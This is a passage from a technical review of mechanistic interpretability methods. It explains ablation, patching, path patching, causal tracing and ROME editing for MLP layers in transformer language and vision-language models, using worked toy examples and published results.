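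Removing neuron A gives 3, and removing neuron B gives 4. Removing A gives the same result as the MLP swap because A is the only neuron that responds to the mask. In a real MLP, thousands of neurons may respond slightly, and the swap includes all of them, so the experimenter doesn't have to choose which ones to remove.

The example starts when s has already reached the reader, so source removal needs an assumption about where s came from. Suppose half came from the source token's embedding and half from the MLPs at its position. Removing those MLPs leaves s = 0.5, which is just too little to activate neuron A, and the output falls by 2.5, to 2.5. Removing only the embedding's half would cause the same drop, while removing both halves would lower the output by 3, so here too the separate effects add up to more than the joint one.

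### When the split is exact

The effects of the two paths add up exactly in the example because the output is the sum of the residual signals and the MLP's output. With a later nonlinear step, they may no longer add up. Suppose another neuron adds ReLU(output − 4) to the output. The clean output becomes 6 and the masked output is still 2, so the total effect is 4. Freezing only the first MLP and swapping only the first MLP, in separate runs, give drops of 2 and 3, which add up to 5.

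Treating the new neuron like the first MLP fixes this. If it is frozen at its clean value of 1, the drop from frozen-MLP masking returns to 1, and the swap still gives 3. This is a good reason to freeze or swap all the later MLPs, not just one. Some nonlinearity remains even then, because later attention layers still compute their weights from the altered stream and the final layer normalization rescales it. In a real model, the effects of the two paths will therefore usually add up to less or more than the total effect.

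Neurons that combine a signal from attention with one from the local token also occur in real models. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) compares pairs of words that share their first token but differ in the second, where the model composes one word but fails to compose the other. The attention output at the second token is almost the same for both words in a pair. Copying that output from the successful run into the failed one in layer 1 closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the MLP's output closed 53%. The MLP had combined the information from the first token with the second token's own embedding, much as neuron A combines s with p.

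Removing several MLPs together can also have a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) examines how GPT-2 small chooses between the names in the earlier John and Mary sentences. Removing the first MLP reversed the sign of the logit difference between the names. Removing any other single MLP had little effect, but removing all but the first brought the logit difference to −1.1, about as low as removing the first alone. A researcher who tested the MLPs one at a time would have concluded that only the first mattered. Removing all the others at once is a severe intervention, so the −1.1 does not show that each of them does something specific to the task.

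### Source and reader removal in a vision-language model

Gupta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do VLMs Fail?*, ran source removal, reader removal and attention masking on the same questions. They used Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a 36-layer transformer that processes pieces of an image, represented as tokens, together with the words of a question. The questions came from GQA, a dataset that marks the image region each question is about. They sampled 500 questions for each of seven operations, such as selecting an object or retrieving an attribute.

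They changed one layer at a time, either blocking attention from the answer position to the object's tokens or setting the MLP output to zero at the answer position or the object's positions. For each question, they took the largest drop in the correct answer's log-probability across the layers. On attribute questions (such as an object's colour) that the model answered correctly, this drop averaged 0.224 when they blocked attention and 1.965 when they zeroed the MLP at the answer position.

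These figures don't mean that the MLPs matter nine times as much, because blocking attention in one layer leaves the object accessible in 35 others, whereas zeroing an MLP removes everything it adds at that layer, including contributions unrelated to the object, like neuron B's. For example, on questions with two options, such as "Is the chain black or yellow?", replacing the object's vectors with an average image vector lowered the log-probability by only about 0.3, so the model hardly relied on the object. Zeroing the MLP at the answer position still lowered it by 1.7 to 1.8.

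Gupta and colleagues therefore rely mainly on comparing questions the model got right with those it got wrong. They express the gap as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by their standard deviation. On questions where the model had to verify something about an object, zeroing the MLP hurt more on the ones it got wrong, with a d of −0.71 at the answer position and −0.49 at the object's positions. On VSR, a second dataset in which each question requires a single spatial judgement, source removal gave significant differences for four of seven types of relation, and reader removal gave none. So source and reader removal can identify different parts of the computation, and a result for one shouldn't be treated as a result for the other.

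The team never combined the attention mask with an intervention on the MLPs, so their results can't show how much of the computation at the answer position used information that attention had brought from the object, rather than the question's wording or general knowledge.

### Masking sentences with the MLPs frozen or swapped

Frozen-MLP masking and the MLP swap can answer that question, and both extend easily to the sentence-level masking of Bogdan and colleagues. The words of the text are the same in every run, so each stored MLP output has an obvious place to go. For a source sentence S and a later sentence T:

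```
R    = all positions after S
mask = block attention from R to S, in every layer and head

clean,  mlp_clean  = run(text)         # store MLP outputs at R
masked, mlp_masked = run(text, mask)   # store them again

frozen  = run(text, mask, MLP outputs at R := mlp_clean)
swapped = run(text,       MLP outputs at R := mlp_masked)

total       = effect(clean, masked,  on T)
around_mlps = effect(clean, frozen,  on T)
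through_mlps = effect(clean, swapped, on T)
leftover    = total - around_mlps - through_mlps
```

The sign := means that the stored values overwrite the MLP outputs in that run. Attention layers run normally apart from the mask and take the altered residual stream as input.

In the frozen run, the MLP outputs still contain information from S, because the model computed them when S was visible. Later attention layers can move that information between positions. The run therefore measures how much worse the prediction gets when S can no longer reach it through attention and the residual stream alone, not what the model does without S.

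Overwriting MLP outputs at every position after S also overwrites those in the sentences between S and T. To test only the MLPs that process T, the experimenter would overwrite outputs only at the positions that predict T's tokens and let the other MLPs compute normally.

The effect measure needs more care than in ordinary masking because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change in the logits. If two paths each shift the logits by the same amount in the same direction, the total KL divergence is about four times that of either path. Subtracting the two separate effects from the total would therefore leave a large remainder even in a model where the paths don't interact. Taking the logarithm, as Bogdan and colleagues do, doesn't make the values additive either. The logit difference between the token in the text and another chosen token is better for splitting an effect,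 but KL divergence still works for ranking pairs of sentences within one type of run.

All source sentences share one clean run, and each then needs three more runs of its own. Bogdan and colleagues' average solution has 144 sentences, so it needs 433 runs, compared with 145 for masking alone. It also has about 4,200 tokens, so each stored set holds up to 200,000 MLP vectors in their 48-layer model. The computation and storage are manageable for a handful of solutions but add up quickly for a large sample.

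### The closest published tests

No published study appears to have used either intervention between sentences of natural-language text. The closest is *Where Grokking Happens* (Yang, 2026), a study of very small models. Grokking is when a network fits its training examples long before it generalizes to new ones. Yang trained two-layer transformers to add numbers modulo 47. Earlier work had shown that networks solve such tasks by representing the numbers as waves of different frequencies.

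Yang removed selected frequency components from the first attention layer's output, which made the correct answers to new sums less likely by an average of 2.73 bits per example. To trace the effect, Yang set each of four outputs (first attention, first MLP, second attention and second MLP) to its value from either the clean run or the altered run, and tested all 16 combinations. When all four values came from the same run, the result had to match that run exactly. This check would also work for the sentence procedure.

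The outputs interact, so it is unclear how much credit each should get. Yang used Shapley values, which average the effect of restoring an output over every order in which the four could be restored, so that the shares always sum to the total. In the worked example, masking attention lowers the output by 3 when done first and by 1 when the MLP has already been zeroed, for an average of 2. Zeroing the MLP also averages 2, and the shares sum to the joint drop of 4. The method prevents double counting, but it splits neuron A's contribution equally between attention and the MLP, even though that contribution depends on both.

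The second MLP carried 2.63 of the 2.73 bits. The direct route accounted for 0.05, the second attention layer for 0.03 and the first MLP for 0.02. Yang hadn't predicted this. The planned test compared the first MLP with the direct route and found no clear difference. Yang then fixed a new prediction about the second MLP and tested it on models trained from 12 other random seeds. In those models, the second MLP carried 2.64 of 2.77 bits, and it carried more than the other three routes combined for every seed.

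In these models, almost all of what the selected attention components contribute depends on a later MLP. Measuring the attention components alone would have given the 2.73 bits without revealing this dependence. However, Yang removed frequency components rather than attention to a position, and a two-layer network that does modular addition is very different from a reasoning model. The finding shows that the split can be very uneven, but it is weak evidence of what the split would be for sentences.

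Two other studies apply the same logic to attention. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) describes removing one attention head while holding four later heads at their clean outputs. It reports the mediated fraction, which is 1 minus the ratio of the effect with the later heads frozen to the effect with them free. In the worked example, the fraction mediated by the MLP is 1 − 1/3, or two thirds. For the galaxies most dimmed by dust, the four heads mediated 0.03 of the effect. Freezing four control heads instead gave −0.04, which indicates how much freezing alone disturbs a model. The study did not freeze any MLPs, so they may have carried much of the effect.

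*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) instead freezes attention, to measure how much of a learned intervention's effect runs through it. On two grammatical phenomena, freezing attention removed a median of 57% to 72% of the effect, depending on the model. On the other tasks it removed 19% to 30%. There is no reason to expect the share that runs through MLPs to be more constant.

### Choosing a replacement value

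Frozen-MLP masking and the MLP swap take their replacement values from another run on the same text. For source, reader and neuron removal, the simplest replacement value is zero. Researchers can also use the component's mean activation over many inputs, or its activation on another input chosen at random (resample ablation). For some tasks, they can construct a matched input that removes only the information under study, for example by changing the names in a sentence, and use the component's activation on that input (counterfactual ablation).

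Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can damage a prediction. Deletion removes information about the input that later components would have used. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which may lead the model to treat the input as a different one or produce a combination of activations that it never encountered in training. A researcher measuring a component's contribution usually wants the effect of deletion alone, but the measured drop in performance includes both.

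Their solution is to replace the component's value with the constant that does the least damage:

a* = argmin_a E[ L(M(X; a), M(X)) ]

M(X) is the full model's prediction on input X, and M(X; a) is its prediction with the component fixed at a. L measures the difference between the two, averaged over inputs from the task. There is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust the constant by gradient descent.

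Replacing a value with a constant deletes all its information about the input, as does replacing it with zero, the mean or a random resample. No method of this kind can do less damage than the best constant, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants, and its average loss can't be lower than that of the best constant in the mixture. Any additional damage from another method must therefore come from spoofing.

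To see the difference in the worked example, suppose that s is 1 for half the inputs and 0 for the other half, and that p is always 1, so the clean output is 5 or 2. The table gives the mean squared change in the output when the experimenter replaces either the MLP's output or the signal s.

| Replacement | MLP output replaced | Signal s replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5 | 4.5 |
| Mean (2 for the MLP, 0.5 for s) | 1 | 3.25 |
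| Random resample | 2 | 4.5 |
| Optimal constant (2 for the MLP, 0.7 for s) | 1 | 2.25 |

The MLP's output goes directly into a sum, so its mean is the best constant. The signal s also passes through neuron A, which stays at zero until s exceeds 0.5. The mean of s does not activate the neuron, but the optimal constant of 0.7 activates it slightly and brings the output to 3.5, halfway between the two clean values.

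Li and Janson compared the methods on the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small, using the task of completing a sentence with the right name. They treated counterfactual ablation as the best existing measure of deletion.

| Replacement | Loss under optimal ablation as a share of the loss under this method (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
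| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Random resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, nearly nine tenths of the damage from setting its output to zero came from the zero itself rather than the missing information. Zeroing also ranks components differently from the other methods, so it does more than inflate the measured damage.

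The choice also affects conclusions about whole circuits, which are small sets of connections that are enough for a task. Li and Janson searched for circuits of 1,000 connections for the name task and ablated everything else. The loss with optimal constants was 32% lower than with counterfactual values, 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with random resamples. They also checked a circuit that researchers had worked out by hand. Under the other methods, an automated search found circuits no larger than this one with 84% to 85% less loss, which would make the manual circuit look poor. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size improved on it by only 29%.

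The argument that optimal ablation minimizes spoofing is sound, but the method's agreement with counterfactual ablation is weaker support, because Li and Janson also argue that counterfactual values can mislead. A counterfactual activation still depends on the input and may preserve useful information about it. The optimal constant is also limited, because it depends on the task and loss and must be fitted for each component.

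Optimal ablation also measures something narrower than importance in the everyday sense. Neuron B in the example always outputs 1, so the best constant is 1 and optimal ablation gives the neuron no importance, even though zeroing it would lower every output by 1. That result is right for measuring what information the neuron provides about the input, but a researcher who wants to know whether the model could do without the neuron's weights would prefer zeroing it.

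### Learning which neurons to switch off

Removing neurons requires choosing which ones to remove. A large model has hundreds of thousands, and testing them one at a time would miss neurons that matter only in combination. To study facts in different question formats, Elhelo and colleagues trained a binary mask over all the attention heads and MLP neurons, where 1 keeps a component and 0 removes it. They trained a separate mask for each combination of fact and format.

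In each layer, the mask multiplies each attention head's result by 0 or 1 just before the attention output matrix, and does the same to each hidden number from the gate and up projections just before the MLP's down projection. Zeroing either of the two factors in a neuron's activation would have the same effect as masking the neuron. Because the mask applies at every position, masking a neuron is equivalent to deleting its weights, so it can't show whether the neuron mattered at the subject, at the final position or somewhere in between.

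Gradient descent can't adjust a value that jumps between 0 and 1, so each component has a continuous score. The score passes through a sigmoid, and the mask is 1 if the result exceeds 0.5. In the backward pass, the training procedure ignores this rounding step (a technique called a straight-through estimator). The scores then change so as to reduce a loss with four parts:

- *Necessity.* Removing the selected components should push the probability of the right answer down to chance.
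- *Sufficiency.* The team replaces the subject's name with placeholders such as "xx", then copies in the selected components' activations from the original prompt. This should restore the right answer.
- *Specificity.* Neither intervention should affect the same fact in other formats or other facts in the same format.
- *Sparsity.* The mask should select as few components as possible.

The sparsity part has separate terms for heads and neurons:

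L_spar = (number of heads removed / number of heads) + (number of neurons removed / number of neurons)

The models have roughly 100 times as many neurons as heads, so the penalty for selecting a head is about 100 times the penalty for selecting a neuron. Counting heads and neurons together would penalize both equally, although a head is a much larger part of the model. Elhelo and colleagues multiplied the sparsity term by 10 and trained each mask for 2,500 steps.

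The resulting sets passed both the sufficiency test and the necessity test described earlier. For facts about official languages in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, copying in the selected activations recovered 69% to 102% of the accuracy lost to the placeholders. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2, the masks contained no attention heads, so MLP neurons were enough to disable a fact in one format. Attention may still have mattered, because the penalty for selecting a head biases the search against using one.

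The method also worked in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-2, where removing a set cut accuracy on its target by 10% to 93% and changed the other results by at most 2%. Copying in the activations selected for fill-in-the-blank questions about official languages also recovered 45% of the lost accuracy on open questions, which was the one clear exception to the separation between formats.

The team had barred each new mask from using components that an earlier one had selected, to keep the sets for different formats apart. When they repeated the training without this rule, the neuron sets for the same fact in two formats still had an average overlap of only 0.05 (shared neurons divided by all neurons in either set), compared with 0.004 for random sets from the same layers.

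A search over so many neurons might find a set that disables almost anything. Elhelo and colleagues respond that they measured the results on question wordings and other facts not used in training. That rules out masks that only work for particular wordings, but other sets might work just as well, and they left open how many. The necessity test also sets activations to zero, so spoofing may account for part of the drop. The sufficiency test is less prone to this because it copies in real activations, although it places them in a run on a different prompt.

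The effect of removing a set also depended on whether the model answered immediately or wrote out its reasoning first. For questions about which country a landmark is in, removing a set from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 lowered direct accuracy by 20% to 72%, but accuracy after written reasoning by only 12% to 30%. Removing the most damaging set for a different format instead lowered direct accuracy by at most 8% and accuracy after written reasoning by 11% to 31%. Written reasoning seems to use neurons that a direct answer in the same format hardly uses. A mask trained on one-token answers may therefore miss many of the neurons that matter when a model reasons over many sentences.

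## Patching feed-forward outputs and isolating single paths

Setting an MLP's output to zero or to an average removes all the information it carries about the input. Activation patching instead replaces the output with the one the same MLP produced on a different input, so only the information that differs between the two inputs changes. If one prompt is about the Eiffel Tower and the other about the Colosseum, the patch changes what the MLP adds about the particular landmark but keeps what it adds for both, such as a higher score for place names.

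### Restoring a clean output and inserting a corrupted one

Patching works in two directions. To restore a clean output, the experimenter runs the corrupted input and overwrites the MLP's output at a chosen layer and position with its stored value from the clean run. To insert a corrupted output, the experimenter runs the clean input and overwrites with the stored value from the corrupted run. Everything after the patch computes normally. With m for the MLP's output, the two effects are:

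restoration effect = output(corrupted, m := m_clean) − output(corrupted)

insertion effect = output(clean) − output(clean, m := m_corrupted)

Dividing either one by output(clean) − output(corrupted) gives the fraction of the behaviour that the patch restores or destroys.

In the earlier two-neuron example, let s = 1 be the clean input and s = 0 the corrupted one. Restoring the MLP's output raises the result from 2 to 4. Inserting the corrupted output is the same as the MLP swap, which lowered the result from 5 to 3, so both effects are 2 out of a possible 3. They agree because the MLP's output goes straight into a sum. They can disagree completely when a later nonlinear step combines two MLPs. Suppose M1 and M2 both output 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run:

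| Later step | Clean result | Corrupted result | M1 restored in the corrupted run | M1 corrupted in the clean run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both: ReLU(M1 + M2 − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Needs either: 1 − ReLU(1 − M1 − M2) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

When the result requires both MLPs, corrupting M1 destroys it, but restoring M1 has no effect. When either MLP is enough, restoring M1 recovers the whole result and corrupting it has no effect. An experimenter who patches in only one direction will therefore miss one of these arrangements.

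A successful restoration shows that the clean output is sufficient for the behaviour, given everything the corrupted run leaves intact. If the experimenter corrupts only the subject of "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model still has the words "is in downtown", which indicate that a location should follow. A damaging insertion shows that the clean output is necessary, given how the rest of the model responds to losing it. An insertion that does no damage is harder to interpret, because another component may have supplied the same information.

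Sufficiency also doesn't show where a computation happens. Restoring the final layer's vector at the last position always brings back the clean prediction, since the model computes the prediction from that vector alone. An MLP output that restores the answer may likewise carry a result computed in earlier layers.

### Causal tracing in GPT-2 XL

Causal tracing, the method that Meng and colleagues applied to the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, is a form of restoration. They selected 1,000 statements that the model completes correctly, to which it gave the right answer an average probability of 27.0%. Each statement then went through three kinds of run:

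1. *Clean run.* The model processes the original prompt, and the experimenter stores every activation.
2. *Corrupted run.* The experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of ordinary token embeddings. The average probability of the right answer falls to 8.47%, over ten noise samples per prompt.
3. *Corrupted run with restoration.* The model processes the same noised prompt, but the experimenter restores chosen activations at one position to their clean values.

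The indirect effect of an activation is the probability of the right answer in the third run minus its probability in the second. Restoration could recover at most the total effect, 18.6 percentage points, by bringing the prediction back to normal.

| Restored activations | Position | Peak average indirect effect | Share of the total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector at one layer | Last subject token | 8.7 points | 47% |
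| MLP outputs in ten neighbouring layers | Last subject token | 6.6 points | 35% |
| Attention outputs in ten neighbouring layers | Last subject token | 1.6 points | 9% |
| Attention outputs in ten neighbouring layers | Last token of the prompt | about 8 points | 43% |

By this measure, the MLPs matter about four times as much as attention at the subject's last token, while attention matters more at the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues infer that middle-layer MLPs retrieve properties of the subject at its last token, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the position where the model predicts the answer. The shares in the table can overlap, because if the same information travels from the MLPs to the later attention layers, restoring it at either stage can recover the answer.

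The 6.6 points come from restoring ten MLPs at once, about a fifth of the model's layers. Restoring a single MLP output generally had a negligible effect, so the result identifies a range of layers rather than a single layer that holds the fact.

Results also varied considerably between prompts. For the location of Mitsubishi Electric, the decisive token was "Mitsubishi", not "Electric", and for the maker of Windows Media Player it was "Windows". When the team picked the best MLP window separately for each prompt, the probability rose to 23.6% on average, nearly the clean level. That figure somewhat overstates the method's effect, because it takes the highest of many noisy measurements for each prompt. When the same location was used for every prompt, the best average was 15.0%.

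Traces of GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX resembled those of GPT-2 XL, with MLPs playing a large role at the subject's last token. But attention in the first layers mattered more at that token than it did in GPT-2 XL, which is relevant to a later disagreement about Qwen models.

### Severing the MLPs at the subject

Restoring a whole vector at the subject's last token affects every later layer, partly through the MLPs at that token. Meng and colleagues separated the effect through these MLPs from the rest with a modified version of causal tracing. They restored the clean vector at one layer, as before, but froze the MLPs at that token at their outputs from the corrupted run, so that they could not respond to the restored vector. Any recovery in the prediction must then have come through paths that bypass those MLPs, which makes this a test of a path-specific effect.

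Severing resembles the MLP swap because in both, the MLPs keep their corrupted outputs while clean information reaches other parts of the model. In severing, though, the clean information is a single restored vector in an otherwise corrupted run.

In GPT-2 XL, severing the MLPs eliminated the effect of restoring the vector in the lowest layers but barely reduced the effect of restoring it in higher layers. This fits the proposed mechanism, because a clean vector from a high layer already contains the outputs of the MLPs below it, while the effect of a clean vector from a low layer still depends on those MLPs. Severing attention in the same way produced no similar gap.

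Severing affects only the MLPs at the chosen token, so the late MLPs at the end of the prompt still respond to whatever attention brings them. The test therefore can't show whether those MLPs transform the retrieved fact. The frozen outputs also come from a run with a noised subject, so some of the lost effect in low layers could come from misleading information (Li and Janson's spoofing) rather than missing information.

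### Path patching

Path patching applies the same idea to a single connection, such as the one from an attention head to an MLP in a later layer. *Interpretability in the Wild* introduced it in 2022 for the John and Mary sentences. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2023) generalised it into a test of whether a chosen set of paths accounts for a behaviour.

Call the component at the start of the path the sender and the one at the end the receiver. A common version measures the damage from sending corrupted information along the path:

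1. Run the clean and corrupted inputs and store all activations from both.
2. Run the clean input again with the sender at its corrupted value. Freeze every component that could relay the change to the receiver at its clean value, let the receiver respond, and store its new output.
3. Run the clean input once more with the sender untouched and the receiver set to the output from step 2. Let everything after the receiver compute normally.
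4. Compare the result with the clean run.

In step 2 the change reaches the receiver only through the residual stream, because the frozen components can't pass it on. Step 3 then measures how much this change in the receiver's input affects the prediction. If the receiver is the prediction head, the output of step 2 already shows that effect. Swapping the roles of the two inputs gives a restoration version, which tests whether clean information along the path is enough to restore the behaviour.

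What counts as a direct path depends on which components are frozen. The 2022 study of names froze the other attention heads but let the MLPs recompute, so a "direct" effect of one head on another could pass through any MLPs in between. That was reasonable for a circuit made up mostly of heads, but it hides what the MLPs contribute. A researcher who wants to know what the MLPs do has to freeze them as well and test them as senders and receivers.

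The compute required limits how many paths researchers can test. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs, which gives more than 11,000 possible sender and receiver pairs, each requiring its own runs. Researchers usually start from the output and work backwards, testing only the senders that feed components already known to matter. Attribution patching, a gradient-based approximation, takes less compute.

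Simple patching can miss components that path patching finds. When Zhang and Nanda restored the output of one attention head at a time on the name task, they detected at most one of the three main heads that copy the correct name, whether they measured probability or logit difference. They concluded that recovering the full circuit requires path patching and extensive manual inspection.

A circuit in GPT-2 small shows why such a search needs to include the MLPs. In *How Does GPT-2 Compute Greater-Than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) studied prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The model gives most of its probability to two-digit numbers above 32, which are the sensible continuations. For the corrupted input, they changed the last two digits of the start year to 01, which makes almost every continuation valid. Using path patching, they found attention heads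 that bring the start year to the last position, and MLPs in the last layers that raise the scores of years after the start year.

In principle, attention could have made the whole comparison, because a head's value and output matrices can map each start year to its own set of scores, including high scores for every later year. Attention masking couldn't have shown whether attention or the MLPs made the comparison. It took interventions on the paths into and out of the late MLPs to show that most of it happens there, after attention has passed along the start year.

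### Noise, token replacement and layer windows

The result of a patching experiment also depends on how the experimenter corrupts the input. Zhang and Nanda repeated the MLP part of causal tracing on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of factual prompts, restoring five neighbouring MLPs at a time at the subject's last token. They corrupted the subject with noise in one version and replaced it with a related subject of the same length in the other.

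The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, in line with the original finding, but the peak hardly stood out with token replacement. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. The first MLPs also had a large effect, but Zhang and Nanda set this aside because the first MLP strongly affects GPT-2's output on any task.

They suspect that noise partly breaks the model instead of just removing information, since no ordinary text produces embeddings like these. In the name task, one attention head in GPT-2's first layer normally helps by signalling that a name has occurred twice. With noise, patching made this head look harmful, and its usual attention pattern had largely disappeared. They call this evidence tentative. Noise also doesn't always exaggerate the role of MLPs; on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, token replacement gave more concentrated effects than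 noise did.

Part of the difference may arise because the two methods remove different information. Noise removes most of the model's information about the subject, so restoring any useful property of the Eiffel Tower can help, including the fact that it is a landmark in a European city. If the Colosseum is the replacement, the corrupted run already contains that property, so only MLP outputs that separate Paris from Rome can have an effect. The middle MLPs could still be important despite the lower peak under token replacement, if much of what they contribute is information that the two subjects share.

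Token replacement is usually safer because both prompts are ordinary text and the wrong answer is a specific alternative. However, it requires matched pairs of prompts, and its conclusions apply only to the contrast in those pairs. Zhang and Nanda recommend token replacement and report that noise also gave erratic results on the greater-than task.

Layer windows also produce sharp peaks. Zhang and Nanda found that restoring several neighbouring MLPs together localized effects more sharply than restoring them one at a time and summing the results. The joint effect can exceed the sum, as it can when several MLPs are removed at once. For example, three restored outputs might together make the right answer score higher than the alternatives when none could do so alone.

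Windows are useful for detecting an effect spread over several layers, but they also make it harder to tell which layer is responsible. In Meng and colleagues' procedure, the window centred on layer l runs from l − 4 to l + 5. If only the MLP in layer 20 mattered, every window centred on layers 15 to 24 would contain it, and the plot would show a plateau ten layers wide.

### Conflicting results in Qwen models

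Most of the evidence so far comes from GPT models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families, each on 100 facts it answered correctly. They ran three experiments at the subject's last token, and the results for Qwen did not agree with each other.

Restoring clean outputs gave a large role to attention in the earliest layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B and of a DeepSeek model built from it. In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, restoration pointed to early MLPs. The team then severed the attention or MLP layers where the restoration effect was most concentrated, and measured how much of the effect disappeared:

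| Model | Drop after severing attention | Drop after severing MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.32% | 69.52% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10.82% | 89.40% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.25% | 83.55% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.14% | 83.60% |

By this test, Qwen depends on MLPs as heavily as LLaMA does, and early attention hardly matters. In the third experiment, Choe and colleagues set the outputs of five consecutive attention or MLP layers to zero, much as Geva and colleagues had done. They measured the share of top tokens related to the subject, as in the attributes rate, but also counted words of similar meaning as matches. Removing early attention substantially lowered this share in Qwen, so attention appeared important again.

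Choe and colleagues attribute the conflict to the structure of attention. If one attention route is closed, information can still reach the token through another, whereas an MLP processes each token separately and provides no alternative route. They conclude that severing fails to suppress attention and that removal is the more reliable test.

The design of the severing experiment suggests a simpler explanation, though alternative routes may well contribute. The experimenter restores a clean vector only at the subject's last token, and the other subject tokens remain noised. Attention at the last token still gathers noised vectors from them even when it is not frozen, so freezing it at its corrupted output changes little. An MLP at the last token computes from the restored vector alone, so freezing it removes a useful response. Restoring a clean attention output, however, brings in information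 that attention collected from intact subject tokens in the clean run. Restoration could therefore show that early attention matters a great deal even if severing it has little effect.

The same reasoning weakens the control in the original GPT-2 experiment, where severing attention made no comparable difference. It doesn't affect the finding that low-layer vectors depend on the MLPs. One could check this by restoring the clean vectors at all the subject's tokens and then severing attention at the last one. If early attention gathers important information from the rest of the name, severing it should now do visible damage.

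However, gathering a name from several tokens can't fully explain the effects of early attention in Qwen. When Choe and colleagues repeated the restoration experiment with 100 facts about single-token subjects, early attention still had stronger effects in Qwen than in the GPT models. Since these subjects have no other tokens to collect from, attention may be transforming the token's own vector or bringing in useful context from the words before it.

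The removal experiment has the same weaknesses as Geva and colleagues' version: zeroing has side effects, and the measure doesn't depend on the right answer. Its results could differ from those of severing partly because the two experiments use different measures.

The results also don't divide neatly by model family. Removal pointed to early attention in LLaMA-3.2-3B and to both attention and MLP layers in a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model derived from Qwen, but it gave inconsistent results in the 7-billion-parameter version. In the wider set of Qwen models, restoration suggested that both early MLPs and early attention play a role. The models' MLP sizes, numbers of heads, attention types and vocabularies did not predict where the effects would concentrate. Early attention seems to contribute to recall alongside MLPs in several models.

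### Patching a language model's MLP outputs into its descendant

Patching can also carry activations from one model to another. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) used this to study vision-language models, which developers often make by attaching an image encoder to an existing language model and training the combination further. Of the 14 combined models they tested, 11 were worse at recalling facts about an entity in a picture than the original language model was when given the entity's name. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 19% of the questions correctly, while its original language model answered 30%. The benchmark excluded questions where the model had failed to recognize the entity in the picture.

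Their hypothesis was that LLaVA-style models recognize entities in pictures too late. The early MLPs can process the tokens of a name straight away, but a picture becomes a usable representation of the entity only in the middle layers, after the information has passed the MLPs that would normally retrieve facts about it.

To test this, for each of three LLaVA-style models, they took 100 questions that the parent answered correctly and the descendant did not. They stored the parent's early MLP outputs over the tokens of the entity's name and wrote them into the same layers of the descendant. The name has no matching position in the picture version of the question, so they used gradients to estimate which starting position would most favour the parent's answer, and patched there.

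This recovered 35% of the gap on average. Patching at random positions recovered 16%, and copying the descendant's own later activations back into earlier layers recovered 13%. The early MLP outputs are evidently still useful to the descendant after further training has changed its weights.

Some of the advantage over patching random positions may come from how the method selects a position. It chooses one by its predicted push towards the parent's answer, and the parent is right on every question in the set. Patching the MLP outputs for a different entity at the chosen position would be a useful control. The patch also left 65% of the gap, so it does not show that missing early MLP outputs are the whole problem.

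Classifier results also support the timing hypothesis. Venhoff and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify the pictured entity from the vectors at each layer. In the LLaVA-style models, the classifiers did poorly in early layers and improved sharply in the middle-to-late ones. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose recall had suffered little or not at all, the classifiers did well at every layer.

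### From patching to claims about storage

Patching shows that an MLP's activation affects a prediction, but this doesn't imply that the MLP's weights store the relevant fact. The MLP may produce a decisive output by transforming information it receives from attention, as in the greater-than circuit, without storing the answer.

Meng and colleagues tried to close this gap by editing. Their method, ROME, treats the second matrix W of an MLP as a memory that maps a key to a value. The key k* is the vector of neuron activations at the subject's last token, averaged over several contexts. The value v* is an output vector, found by gradient descent, that makes the model give a new answer. The edit is

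Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The matrix C summarizes the keys that occur in ordinary text. Multiplying Ŵ by k* gives exactly v*, and the term C⁻¹ minimizes the change in the outputs for other keys. After such edits, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 100% of the edited statements and 96.4% of paraphrases. For statements about similar subjects, it still gave the true answer the higher probability in 75.4% of cases, down from 78.1% before editing. Edits worked best at the subject's last token in the middle layers, where causal tracing had found the largest MLP effects, and Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation of the tracing results.

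Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that this comparison uses averages over many facts. If tracing finds where each fact is stored, editing a fact should work best in the layers where tracing places it. They tested 652 facts in GPT-J and found that many traced to layers outside the range that editing methods usually change, yet edits within that range still worked.

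The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success. Adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing and success was −0.13.

These figures need care because ROME succeeded almost completely at every layer tested except the last, with an average score above 96%, which left little variation between facts to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these conditions, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing results still explained at most 3.2 percentage points more. The link between tracing and editing success was strongest when they edited the model to give the right answer to a noised prompt, the situation that causal tracing creates.

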